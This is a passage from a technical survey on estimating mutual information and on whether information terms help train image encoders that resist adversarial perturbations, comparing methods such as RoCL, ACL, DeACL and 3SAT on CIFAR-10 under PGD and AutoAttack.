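Better estimates brought no improvement. The network trained with the spherical score (last row) collapsed, although in theory this score has the same ideal solution as the second row, the true density ratio. Ryu and colleagues attribute the collapse to how the optimisation proceeded. Training can therefore lead to collapse even when the objective penalises it at the optimum.

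The poor result for Jensen-Shannon only partly agrees with earlier work. Hjelm and colleagues also found that InfoNCE often gave better representations, but the gap narrowed on harder data, and Jensen-Shannon did better when there were few shuffled pairs to compare.

### Limits on measurement

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on every estimator that, for any distribution, returns a value below the true mutual information with probability at least 99%. Given N ≥ 50 samples, such an estimator returns at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 96%. For 50,000 samples, the limit is 26.6 nats.

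They show the idea in a simpler case, a lower bound on the divergence KL(p‖q) when p is known and only samples from q are available. They replace q with a mixture that draws from p with probability 1/N and from q otherwise. The mixture gives every outcome at least 1/N of its probability under p, so the divergence from p to the mixture is at most ln N. But N draws from the mixture have at least a one-in-four chance of including none from p, in which case they are indistinguishable from draws from q. A method whose lower bound must also hold for the mixture therefore cannot give a bound above ln N for q.

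The theorem does not rule out estimates without guarantees or methods that make assumptions about the data. McAllester and Stratos themselves proposed one such method, which fits one probability model to X and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second estimated entropy from the first. The table shows results in nats for pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, with 128 samples per training step.

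| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

InfoNCE levels off at ln 128 ≈ 4.85. The figures are a best case for every method because McAllester and Stratos tuned each one using the true mutual information. The difference-of-entropies estimator also needs a good probability model, which is easy to supply for Gaussian data but much harder for representations that change throughout training.

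*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) reports an error bound for critic-based estimates that shrinks roughly as 1/√n with n samples, provided that the distribution is sufficiently regular and has bounded support. The sampling error in this bound grows with the number of dimensions d, as d^(3/2). The original MINE paper claimed a similarly favourable rate, but McAllester and Stratos found a mistake in the proof. The corrected bound depends exponentially on the size of the critic's scores.

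Variance is the more immediate problem in training. Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that, even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least

(e^I − 1)/n

where n is the number of shuffled pairs. MINE has the same limit when n is large. With 256 shuffled pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.19 nats for a true value of 2.30, 1.0 for 5.55 and 9.3 for 10. Very few shuffled pairs have high scores, but those few dominate the average of e^T, and a batch that happens to miss them gives an estimate that is far too high. InfoNCE varies much less, at the price of its ceiling.

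Song and Ermon reduced the variance by limiting how large or small e^T can be in the shuffled average. On Gaussian data, this cut the variance by nearly two orders of magnitude compared with NWJ, with similar bias. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they also tested whether two independent images gave twice the mutual information of one, as they should. They compared images with their own top rows, and as the number of visible rows grew, every critic-based estimate for two images fell to about the estimate for one.

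More recent work has widened the choice of estimators. Foresti and colleagues compared classical, critic-based and diffusion-based estimators, and found that each kind beat the others on some tasks. Diffusion-based estimators learn how noise turns the data into a simpler distribution, and their estimates have no ceiling at high mutual information. But *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) reports that these estimators need much more data and computation, and that most tests of estimators had used only around ten dimensions. Refitting a diffusion model each time the encoder changes would take a lot of computation.

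A stable estimate can also be wrong. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, tested critics on artificial data with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions. All three kinds of estimator gave similar results from run to run and ranked stronger signals above weaker ones, but they missed much of the information. A critic given only the one relevant direction recovered 98.7% and 93.3% of the information.

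A single critic can also be fragile. In an experiment on a protein model, one critic scored −0.064 in the original run and 0.623 in a replication with the same code, data and random seed. Rerunning the experiment on two machines with different hardware reproduced both numbers exactly.

An estimate that is too low can still be useful for training if it rises and falls with the true value. *NMINE* (2026) found this on Gaussian data with up to eight dimensions, where its estimates were too low but correctly ordered. A low estimate alone doesn't show that the encoder has collapsed, because a weak critic can produce the same value. However, a valid lower bound clearly above zero rules out complete collapse.

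### What an attacker changes

In ordinary training without labels, the encoder changes while the images and the rules for altering them stay fixed. In adversarial training, the altered images change too, because each attack targets the current weights. A trained critic has learned from earlier encoders and attacks, so it lags behind the current ones.

In MINE, a lagging critic mainly loosens the bound, since any critic gives a valid bound when the averages are exact. But the encoder follows that critic's gradient, which may favor differences that the current attack can already erase. MINE also smooths its gradient with a moving average of e^T over past batches, which includes attacks that no longer occur. The cosine score in InfoNCE has no weights of its own, so it cannot lag.

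If the attacker targets the estimate itself, the estimate can drop because the perturbation destroyed information or only because it made the critic inaccurate. The reversed representations, for example, kept all their information, yet the bound was −10 nats. Training against such an attack may still be useful, but the resulting estimate is a poor measure of how much information the attack removed.

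The proof that InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information also requires the pairs to be independent. If PGD raises the loss of a whole batch, each perturbation depends on the other images, so the pairs are not independent. Tschannen and colleagues proved that, with dependent pairs, InfoNCE is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound, and it exceeded the true value in their Gaussian example. *Conditional Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) shows that, in the extreme case, a related bound goes to infinity when only wrong answers with very low scores are picked. An overestimate seems less likely under attack, because the attacker picks perturbations that make the task harder, but the proof no longer rules it out.

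InfoNCE also treats other images of the same class as wrong answers. In a random batch of 256 CIFAR-10 images, each image shares its class with about 25 others. A network that maps each class to a single point would be ideal for classification, but its loss would be about ln 25.6 ≈ 3.24, and training could lower it only by separating images of the same class.

The loss also pushes each image hardest away from the images most similar to it, which are often of the same class. The push away from each wrong answer is proportional to its softmax probability, so at τ = 0.1 an image with a similarity of 0.9 gets e⁴ ≈ 55 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.5. This does not necessarily reduce accuracy on clean images, because a linear classifier can still separate classes whose members are spread out. It may reduce accuracy under attack, though, because the details that distinguish one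 cat from another can be small enough for a perturbation to change.

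## Does maximising mutual information produce robust representations without labels?

Maximising mutual information without labels can produce useful and fairly robust representations if training also includes an attack. On CIFAR-10, the best such methods come close to ordinary supervised adversarial training but remain about ten points behind the best supervised network of the same size. The main experiments do not isolate the information term, so it is unknown how much it contributes to this success.

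A representation that avoids collapse is not necessarily useful, and a useful one is not necessarily robust. A linear classifier's accuracy on clean images is evidence that the representation has not collapsed and is useful, but only accuracy under a strong attack is evidence that it is robust. SimCLR trains without labels or an attacker, applying InfoNCE to two randomly altered copies of each image. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Tack and Hwang, 2020) reports that a linear classifier on SimCLR's representation reached 91.3% accuracy on clean images and 0.6% under PGD.

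### How much information survives an attack?

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, measure robustness by the information that an attack can remove. They define the representation vulnerability of an encoder g as

RV(g) = max over X′ of [ I(X; g(X)) − I(X′; g(X′)) ]

where X′ is a perturbed version of the whole image distribution in which no image has moved by more than ε.

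Suppose an encoder outputs +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the two are equally common. The output carries 0.693 nats of information about the input. An attacker who can change any output does the most damage by moving every dog to +1 and leaving the cats at +1. All outputs are then equal, so they carry no information, and the vulnerability is 0.693 nats. Flipping every output would remove no information, because cats and dogs would still have different outputs.

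A constant encoder's output carries no information about its input, so its vulnerability is zero. Low vulnerability is therefore useful only if mutual information is also high. The difference I(X;Z) − RV(g) combines the two and equals the worst-case mutual information, which is the amount left after the most damaging perturbation.

Zhu and colleagues proved that this quantity limits every classifier built on the representation. For K equally common classes,

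error under attack ≥ 1 − ( I(X;Z) − RV(g) + ln 2 ) / ln K

In the proof, the label influences the image, the attacker changes the image to X′, the encoder g turns X′ into a representation, and the classifier makes a prediction from it. No step can add information about the label, so the prediction contains at most I(X′; g(X′)) of information about the label. Fano's inequality converts this limit into a minimum error rate. The argument holds for every allowed X′ and every classifier, so it also holds for the X′ that minimises I(X′; g(X′)).

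With ten classes and a worst-case mutual information of 1.08 nats, accuracy under attack cannot exceed 77%. At zero nats the upper bound is 30%, although a constant encoder can reach only 10%. Above 1.61 nats the bound no longer limits accuracy.

A lower bound on error can show that a representation is bad, but not that it is good. An encoder that records only which of ten equally common brightness levels an image has could keep all 2.30 nats of its information under attack and still be useless for predicting the class.

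The bound is also hard to apply to real networks. Zhu and colleagues used MINE to estimate the information in the logits of several CIFAR-10 networks. For adversarially trained networks, the estimates implied accuracy limits of about 75%, while the measured accuracy was about 50%. For ordinary networks, the limit was about 30% and the measured accuracy was close to zero. But these limits are valid only if the information is exact or overestimated, and MINE tends to underestimate it. Over the 10,000 test images, the exact value could be as high as ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats, because it falls below that only when the logits of different images coincide exactly.

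The link between vulnerability and robustness is tighter in a simple model with two Gaussian classes and an encoder that outputs only the sign of a linear score. Let G be the adversarial gap, meaning the accuracy that the best non-constant classifier loses under attack, and let h(p) be the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The proof gives

ln 2 − h(½ − G/2) ≤ RV(g) ≤ ln 2 − h(½ − G)

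(The published theorem has the two limits in the opposite order.) A gap of 20 points corresponds to a vulnerability between 0.020 and 0.082 nats, and a gap of 40 points to one between 0.082 and 0.368 nats. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10 across several network designs. Networks with less vulnerable logits tended to lose less accuracy under attack.

### Training on the worst case

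To train an encoder without labels, Zhu and colleagues maximise

I(X; g(X)) − β · RV(g)

A constant encoder scores zero for every β. The vulnerability can never exceed the information, so no encoder scores below zero when β is at most 1. With a larger β, some encoders do. For example, an encoder with 2 nats of information and a vulnerability of 1.5 scores 0.5 at β = 1 and −1 at β = 2.

Zhu and colleagues set β to 1, which makes the objective equal to the worst-case mutual information. Each training step first uses PGD to alter a batch of images to lower MINE's estimate, then updates the critic and the encoder to raise it. On CIFAR-10, the attack used seven PGD steps with ε = 8/255.

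After this training, they froze the encoder and used labels to train a small two-layer classifier on its 64-dimensional output, with either clean or adversarial images. The baseline encoder was Deep InfoMax, which maximises mutual information without an attack. The table gives results on CIFAR-10, with PGD as the test attack.

| Encoder | Training of the classifier | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
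|---|---|---|---|
| Deep InfoMax | Clean images | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| Deep InfoMax | Adversarial images | 29.8% | 15.1% |
| Worst-case information | Clean images | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| Worst-case information | Adversarial images | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| Supervised adversarial training of the whole network | Adversarial images | 70.7% | 40.5% |

The encoder trained on the worst case did not collapse, and its representation was slightly more useful than that of Deep InfoMax. However, the encoder's accuracy under attack was only four points above chance with a classifier trained on clean images. Most of the robustness appeared when the classifier was also trained on labelled adversarial images. The encoder still made a difference, since the same classifier training with a Deep InfoMax encoder reached only half the robust accuracy.

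The gap between the worst-case encoder and a supervised network varied by dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the encoder reached 70.4% accuracy under attack and the supervised network 77.6%. On MNIST the figures were 60.6% and 95.7%, and on SVHN they were 40.2% and 65.4%.

On SVHN, adversarially training the classifier on top of Deep InfoMax gave 19.59% accuracy on both clean and attacked images in all four runs. That is the share of the most common digit in the test set, so the classifier was predicting that digit for every image. The same happened with linear classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. A classifier trained on clean images reached 50% on SVHN, so the encoder had not collapsed, but its representation was so fragile that adversarial training produced no better defence than a constant prediction.

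The baseline keeps the information term but drops the worst case, so these experiments test the effect of the attack. They measure robustness only with PGD, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

### Self-supervised Adversarial Training

The earlier *Self-Supervised Adversarial Training* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) maximises the mutual information between clean and adversarial representations, I(Z;Z′). It starts from an encoder already trained without labels, so training does not have to escape from a collapsed state. For each image, the attack picks 300 images of another class and moves the image's representation towards theirs. Training then updates the encoder to raise the InfoNCE bound on I(Z;Z′), which cannot exceed 4.6 nats with batches of 100.

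Chen and colleagues describe the method as label-free, but picking images of another class requires labels or some substitute for them, such as clusters.

A nearest-neighbour classifier labelled each image by comparing it with the 75 closest training images. Before any adversarial training, a self-supervised encoder called AMDIM had 84.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ten-step attack with ε = 0.03, slightly below 8/255, left 51.9% of its correct predictions unchanged. A supervised version of the same network had 92.0% clean accuracy and kept 18.7% of its correct predictions.

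These figures suggest that the attack was weak. SimCLR, which also had no adversarial training, fell to 0.6% under PGD at almost the same ε, although its encoder and classifier were different. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives no useful gradient, so Chen and colleagues attacked the representation instead. Their attack moved the representation towards 300 chosen images, and may have missed easier ways to change the prediction.

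Chen and colleagues report that their training made the encoders much more robust to this attack, with a slight loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it still did worse than two supervised methods, one of them adversarial logit pairing. On STL-10, which has 5,000 labelled training images and 100,000 unlabelled ones, it gave a better balance between clean and robust accuracy than the supervised methods did. Without testing against a stronger attack, it is hard to tell how much of the gain is real.

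### Adversarial contrastive learning

Later methods build the attack into SimCLR. The method of Kim and colleagues, called RoCL, works in four steps:

1. Alter each image x twice at random, by cropping, flipping and changing colours, which gives t(x) and t′(x).
2. Run PGD on t(x) to raise the InfoNCE loss, so that the network confuses it with other images in the batch.
3. Train the encoder to bring t(x), t′(x) and the adversarial copy together and to push the other images away.
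4. Freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on its representation with labels.

The attack needs no labels, because each image counts as its own class, but the choice of loss function affects the trained network's robustness. When Kim and colleagues attacked cosine similarity alone, the network's accuracy under PGD was 9.3%, compared with 40.3% when they attacked the full InfoNCE loss and 40.1% when they attacked squared distance.

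Some theory supports using such an encoder for classification. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) cites a result that, under certain conditions, the contrastive loss is an upper bound on the expected supervised loss. The paper also describes "robustness inheritance", in which a classifier trained only on clean images gains robustness from an adversarially trained encoder.

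In *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested three versions of their method, ACL. The first compares two adversarial copies of an image, the second compares an adversarial copy with a clean one, and the third, called "dual stream", adds the loss for a pair of adversarial copies to the loss for a pair of clean copies. They used each pre-trained network as the starting point for supervised training with the TRADES loss.

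| Starting point | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 79.9% | 49.4% |
| SimCLR | 81.6% | 50.0% |
| Two adversarial copies | 78.7% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial and clean copy | 80.8% | 52.1% |
| Dual stream | 82.2% | 52.8% |

Comparing only adversarial copies gave lower clean accuracy than starting from random weights. The dual stream gave the best clean and robust accuracy. A network that started from it passed 47% robust accuracy after one epoch, while one that started from random weights needed 75 epochs. The advantage was much larger with few labels. When only 1% of the training images had labels, starting from the dual stream raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 50.7%, mainly because it led to much better predicted labels for the other images.

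The dual stream also shows that a useful representation can lack robustness. Like Waseda and colleagues' method, it has separate batch normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images, but all the other encoder weights are shared. Jiang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on clean images. With the layers for clean images, accuracy was 91.0% without an attack and 0.2% under attack. With the layers for adversarial images, it was 79.8% and 30.3%. Training the classifier on adversarial images instead raised accuracy under attack to 44.2% with the layers for adversarial images, but only to 0.3% with the layers for clean images.

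### How robust are these encoders under AutoAttack?

RoCL at first seemed to match supervised training. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues measured 40.3% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a linear classifier trained on clean images, and 47.7% with one trained on adversarial images. Standard supervised adversarial training reached 44.5% and TRADES 48.0%.

In *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) evaluated RoCL with a linear classifier and found 39.5% accuracy under PGD but only 23.4% under AutoAttack. Running PGD for longer would not have revealed this, since Kim and colleagues had still measured 39.7% with 100 steps. RoCL probably made the gradients misleading for PGD, much as logit pairing did. ACL's accuracy fell less, from 42.9% under PGD to 39.1% under AutoAttack.

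The next table compares the encoders under AutoAttack. All the networks are ResNet-18, and the label-free encoders stay frozen while a linear classifier learns from clean labelled images. The figures for DynACL, DynACL-AIR, 3SAT and the best supervised network come from *3SAT* (Fang, He and colleagues, AAAI 2025). The others come from the DeACL paper (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues).

| Method | Main safeguard against collapse | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
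|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | InfoNCE | 79.9% | 23.4% |
| ACL | InfoNCE | 77.9% | 39.1% |
| AdvCL | InfoNCE | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| DynACL | InfoNCE | 77.4% | 45.0% |
| DynACL-AIR | InfoNCE | 78.1% | 45.2% |
| DeACL | Frozen target | 80.2% | 45.3% |
| 3SAT | Predictor and slowly updated target | 89.1% | 49.7% |
| Supervised adversarial training | Labels | 79.9% | 46.2% |
| Best supervised ResNet-18 | Labels | 84.6% | 55.5% |

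AdvCL adds a copy of each image that keeps only its fine detail, and a training signal from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet. DynACL adjusts the strength of the random alterations during training, and DynACL-AIR also penalises changes in the output.

Small differences in the table are not reliable. Fang and colleagues report 37.5% for AdvCL, five points lower than the DeACL paper, and 26.1% for RoCL, nearly three points higher. The gap between label-free and supervised training also depends on the supervised baseline, since DynACL-AIR is one point behind the plain supervised network and about four behind TRADES, which reached 49% in Waseda and colleagues' experiments.

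None of these encoders has collapsed, and their clean accuracies are close to or above those of supervised adversarial training. They differ mainly in robustness. The two most robust label-free methods are those that do not use InfoNCE during adversarial training.

### Learning first, then adding robustness

DeACL, short for Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning, separates the two tasks. SimCLR first trains an ordinary encoder, which then stays frozen and gives each image a target vector z₁. A second encoder, f, learns to match these targets while resisting attacks:

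D( f(x), z₁ ) + 2 · D( f(x′), f(x) )

where D is a cosine distance. The attack chooses x′ to move f(x′) as far as possible from z₁. A constant f would reduce the second term, an ordinary consistency loss, to zero, but it could not match the different targets in the first.

Zhang and colleagues argue that one-stage methods have to compromise between incompatible settings. SimCLR needs strong random alterations of the images, but applying them to both the clean and the adversarial images in the second stage of DeACL cut AutoAttack accuracy from 45.3% to 6.9%. DeACL avoids this conflict by using strong alterations in the first stage and weak ones in the second. It also took 0.45 GPU-days to train, compared with 2.65 for ACL and 12.6 for AdvCL.

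3SAT instead trains for both aims at once, without an information term. It builds on BYOL, a label-free method that trains a predictor network to match a slowly updated copy of the encoder, without having to push the representations of different images apart. 3SAT also minimises the squared distance between the normalised representations of an unaltered image and its adversarial copy.

Training collapsed when this extra distance had its full weight from the start. Fang and colleagues explain that an image and its adversarial copy look so alike that the encoder can easily learn a trivial solution before it has learned anything useful. They prevented this by raising the weight gradually:

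s(t) = max( 0, (t − W) / (T − W) )

Here t is the current epoch, T the total number of epochs, and W the length of a warm-up without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, W was zero, so the weight rose from the first epoch. On CIFAR-100, a warm-up of 200 epochs out of 1,000 raised clean accuracy from 51.1% to 57.9% and AutoAttack accuracy from 25.0% to 28.0%.

The paper's most striking figure, 66.8% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, doesn't measure learning without labels, because Fang and colleagues fine-tuned that network on adversarial images with all the labels. The figure without labels is 49.7%. The gain from fine-tuning is also unusually large, at 17 points for 3SAT compared with 5 for DynACL-AIR.

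### Is the information term responsible?

None of these papers reports an experiment that isolates the effect of the information term, which would require training the same network with and without it while keeping the attack, alterations and consistency loss the same. Zhu and colleagues removed the attack and kept the information term, as did the comparisons of RoCL and ACL with SimCLR.

InfoNCE would make the experiment easy, because its loss for one image splits into a consistency part and a part that spreads the representations out:

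−s(z, z′)/τ + ln Σⱼ exp( s(z, z′ⱼ)/τ )

Dropping the second part would leave plain matching, which collapsed in Hua and colleagues' experiments without an attacker. It would likely collapse under attack too.

In the nearest published experiment, Zhang and colleagues added a contrastive term to the second stage of DeACL, where frozen targets already prevent collapse. The term could therefore only help in other ways, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 45.3% to 34.2% and clean accuracy from 80.2% to 72.2%. The settings may partly explain the drop, since contrastive learning usually relies on strong augmentations and a projector, and the second stage of DeACL uses neither.

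The frozen targets do not have to come from InfoNCE either. Zhang and colleagues replaced SimCLR in the first stage with other label-free methods and kept the second stage the same. AutoAttack accuracy was 46.3% with MoCo v2, another contrastive method, and 44.1% with BYOL. VICReg and Barlow Twins, which prevent collapse by controlling the variance and correlation of the output dimensions, gave 43.7% and 41.3%. Contrastive targets gave slightly higher accuracy but were not necessary.

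These results show that an information term can keep a label-free encoder from collapsing during adversarial training, but they give little reason to think that it adds robustness when something else already prevents collapse.

### Measuring robustness without labels

All the accuracies so far depend on a labelled test set. A test without labels has to compare representations directly, and similarity between clean and attacked images is not enough. *C-LEAD* (2025), for example, reports that contrastive adversarial training gives perturbed images representations similar to those of the originals, but a constant encoder, which maps every image to the same representation, would make them identical.

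Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, compare the effect of an attack with the distances between different images. Their breakaway risk is

P[ d(f(x̂), f(x₂)) < d(f(x̂), f(x)) ]

where x̂ is the perturbed copy of x whose representation has moved furthest, x₂ is another random image and d is a distance. It is the chance that the attack moves an image's representation closer to the other image's than to its own original. Nearest-neighbour accuracy is stricter, as it requires the attacked image to stay closer to its original than to any other image in the dataset. Overlap risk is the chance that two images, each attacked to resemble the other, end up with their representations in the wrong order.

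These measures compare distances, so shrinking every representation does not improve them. But a constant encoder gets a perfect score on all three, because every distance is zero and none is smaller than another. The table shows these scores alongside Petrov and Kwiatkowska's results for MoCo v2, before and after brief adversarial training on its contrastive loss. The last row gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on clean ImageNet images.

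| Measure | MoCo v2 | After adversarial training | Constant encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.000% | 0% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 64.4% | 100% |
| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Linear classifier, clean accuracy | 67% | 57% | 0.1% |

Breakaway risk was already low for the original encoder, because a random second image is usually far away. Nearest-neighbour accuracy shows that encoder's weakness much better. The measures can also rank encoders differently. Among the standard encoders that Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested, AMDIM had the highest breakaway risk but the lowest overlap risk.

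One of their measures does detect a constant encoder. It is the share of random image pairs whose representations are no further apart than those of an attacked image and its original. A constant encoder makes all these distances zero, so the share is 100%, the worst possible score. For MoCo v2 under a 50-step attack with ε = 0.05, the median was 99.9% before adversarial training and 3.4% after.

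Good scores on these measures did not guarantee a robust classifier. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also altered pictures of cats so that their representations resembled those of dogs, and vice versa, then checked whether this fooled a linear classifier. With three attack steps, adversarial training cut the attacks' success rate from 34% to 15%. With 50 steps, the rate fell only from 76% to 72%, although successful attacks on the adversarially trained encoder distorted the pictures more visibly.

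## Does a mutual-information term help when labels are available?

A mutual-information term adds little to adversarial training when every image has a label. On CIFAR-10, two of the best-tested methods gain one to four points of accuracy over their closest baselines under PGD, but less than one point under AutoAttack. These gains are poor evidence that the term prevents collapse, because the loss on the labels already penalises a constant output and the baselines had not collapsed.

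Researchers also disagree about whether training should raise or lower the information that the output carries about the image. Some methods raise it, while others lower it because surplus information gives an attacker more to exploit.

### Mutual information between two predictions

Atsague, Fakorede and Tian (2021), in *A Mutual Information Regularization for Adversarial Training*, add two terms to the labelled adversarial loss in a method called MIMAE-AT. Let Ŷ and Ŷ′ be labels sampled from the predicted probabilities for a clean image x and its adversarial copy x′. In outline, the loss is

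L(f(x′), y) − a · I(Ŷ;Ŷ′) + b · (mean absolute difference between the logits of x and x′)

where a and b are weights. A constant output makes both added terms zero. The logit term is needed because mutual information alone does not require the two predictions to agree.

Atsague and colleagues report that MIMAE-AT improved on the state of the art, but such a gain can have several causes. In the invented example from the discussion of labels, a constant prediction has a lower loss than the model once the consistency weight exceeds 8.5. If the model's predictions share 1.2 nats of mutual information and the mutual-information term has weight a = 1, that limit rises to about 14.5. The term would therefore change which of the two has the lower loss only for consistency weights between 8.5 and about 14.5.

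The term can also improve robustness when there is no collapse to prevent. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a network that has not collapsed gives the correct animal a probability of 0.9 on clean images and 0.6 on attacked ones. I(Ŷ;Ŷ′) is then 0.013 nats. If the network becomes more robust and gives the correct animal 0.9 under attack as well, I(Ŷ;Ŷ′) rises to 0.222 nats, so maximising the term favours the more robust network.

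To show that the mutual-information term prevents collapse, an experiment would have to show that removing it makes the network merge classes or assign every image to the same class. Ordinary baselines trained with labels do neither. For example, one ResNet-18 trained with standard adversarial training classifies 83.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

### Natural and adversarial information

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced that baseline in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Mutual Information Estimation*. They argue that raising the mutual information between an attacked image and its output can backfire. An attacked image is the sum of a clean image X and noise N, and the output Z can depend on either. They therefore aim to raise I(X;Z), which they call the natural mutual information, and lower I(N;Z), the adversarial mutual information.

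Zhou and colleagues were motivated by an experiment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an ordinary ResNet-18. The estimated mutual information between an attacked image and its output was lower than that between a clean image and its output, but clearly higher than that between the attacked image's output and the clean original. They attribute the difference to the adversarial noise.

To justify the split, they prove an identity that relates the information in the attacked image to the two parts, then drop the terms they expect to be small:

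I(X+N; Z) ≈ I(X;Z) + I(N;Z)

One of the dropped terms is the information that X, N and Z all share, which can be large. Suppose an attack adds one fixed pattern to every cat and another to every dog, and each pattern flips the prediction. Both the animal and the pattern can then be inferred from the output, so I(X;Z) and I(N;Z) are both 0.693 nats. Their sum is 1.386, but the attacked image and the output share only 0.693. The same problem arises whenever the clean image determines the noise, because I(X;Z) then already equals I(X+N;Z). PGD comes close to this case, since its noise depends on the image, the label and a random starting point.

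The method can still work without the identity, because its estimators act as trained scores and not as exact measurements. Zhou and colleagues first take a ResNet-18 that has already had adversarial training. They then train two critics of the Deep InfoMax type, Eₙ for the natural information and Eₐ for the adversarial information, to maximise

Eₙ(f(x)) − Eₙ(f(x′))  and  Eₐ(f(x′)) − Eₐ(f(x))

The natural critic learns to score outputs for clean images higher than outputs for attacked ones, and the adversarial critic learns the reverse. Without this training, the scores for clean and attacked images were too similar to be very useful. Both critics train only on images that the network classifies correctly before the attack and wrongly after it.

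The critics then stay fixed while the classifier trains on the labelled adversarial loss plus 5 times

d( Eₙ(f(x′)), Eₙ(f(x)) ) + d( Eₐ(f(x′)), Eₐ(f(x)) ) + 0.1 · [ Eₐ(f(x′)) − Eₙ(f(x′)) ]

where d is a cosine distance. The first two parts match the scores of an image and its adversarial copy, and the last part raises the natural score and lowers the adversarial one. Removing either critic, or the last part, reduced accuracy under PGD.

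This mutual-information term cannot move a network away from a constant output, because it uses only the images in each batch whose prediction changes from right to wrong under attack. A constant classifier has no such images, so the term is zero.

The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 40-step PGD attack. "Plain information" is a baseline that Zhou and colleagues adapted from Zhu and colleagues' worst-case method. It combines labelled adversarial training with maximising the mutual information between the attacked image and the network's output. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives consistency more weight on images where the network assigns the true class a low probability.

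| Training | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 83.39% | 42.38% | 39.01% |
| Standard + plain information | 80.32% | 40.76% | 36.05% |
| Standard + natural and adversarial information | 83.41% | 44.79% | 39.26% |
| TRADES | 80.70% | 46.29% | 42.71% |
| TRADES + natural and adversarial information | 80.67% | 47.53% | 43.39% |
| MART | 78.21% | 50.23% | 43.96% |
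| MART + natural and adversarial information | 78.38% | 51.69% | 44.42% |

The plain mutual-information term lowered every score by one to three points. The split version raised PGD accuracy by 1.2 to 2.4 points and AutoAttack accuracy by 0.3 to 0.7 points. None of the three AutoAttack gains is convincing alone, because the standard deviations under AutoAttack are 0.5 to 0.8 points and Zhou and colleagues do not state the number of runs. But all three gains are positive, as are the three on Tiny-ImageNet, where the largest is 1.0 point, so a small real benefit is plausible.

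The gain was larger against weaker attacks. When Zhou and colleagues generated the altered images by running AutoAttack on a different network, accuracy rose from 60.9% to 63.7%.

### The case for removing information

The information bottleneck is a principle for learning representations that keep what predicts the label and discard the rest. It minimises

I(X;Z) − λ · I(Y;Z)

where Y is now the true class. In adversarial training, the argument is that a representation that records fine details of the image also records small changes to them, and an attacker can use those changes to alter the prediction.

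Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *InfoAT*, support this argument by finding that a network misclassifies images with high mutual information after smaller perturbations. However, their measure for a single image is the entropy of its softmax output, H(p(x)). Averaged over images, this is H(Ŷ|X), which is subtracted from H(Ŷ) to give mutual information. An image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes scores 0.693, while one with 0.99 and 0.01 scores 0.056. The finding therefore means that images the network classifies with low confidence are easier to attack, which is unsurprising because they tend to lie near a decision boundary.

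The InfoAT loss uses this entropy twice:

L(f(x′), y) + 2.5 · H(p(x)) · ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖² − 0.2 · H(p(x′))

The middle term is a consistency loss that gives more weight to uncertain images. The last term rewards uncertain predictions under attack, although the paper describes it as raising mutual information. A uniform constant output gets the largest reward, which lowers its total loss from 2.303 to 1.842. The labels in InfoAT therefore have to prevent collapse despite this term.

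*Revisiting Hilbert-Schmidt Information Bottleneck for Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2021) applies a bottleneck to every intermediate layer and measures dependence between layers with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) instead of mutual information. HSIC is high when images that are similar in one set of values are also similar in another. It is easier to compute than mutual information, and both are zero for a constant representation.

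Xu, Perin and Picek (2023), in *IB-RAR*, use the same criterion in the loss

L + α · Σ I(X;T) − β · Σ I(Y;T)

where T is the output of a layer and the sums run over layers. They found that a few late layers gave most of the robustness. They also switch off the 5% of channels in the last convolutional layer that depend least on the label. With adversarial training and VGG16, an older network design, IB-RAR raised PGD accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.5% to 45.1%. With ResNet-18 the gain was only 0.3 points. Both results are averages of three runs.

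Yu, Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Learning Shared Information*, treat the clean image and its adversarial copy as two views of the same thing. They divide the information in the representation z as follows:

I(x;z) = I(x;z|x′) + I(x;x′) − I(x;x′|z)

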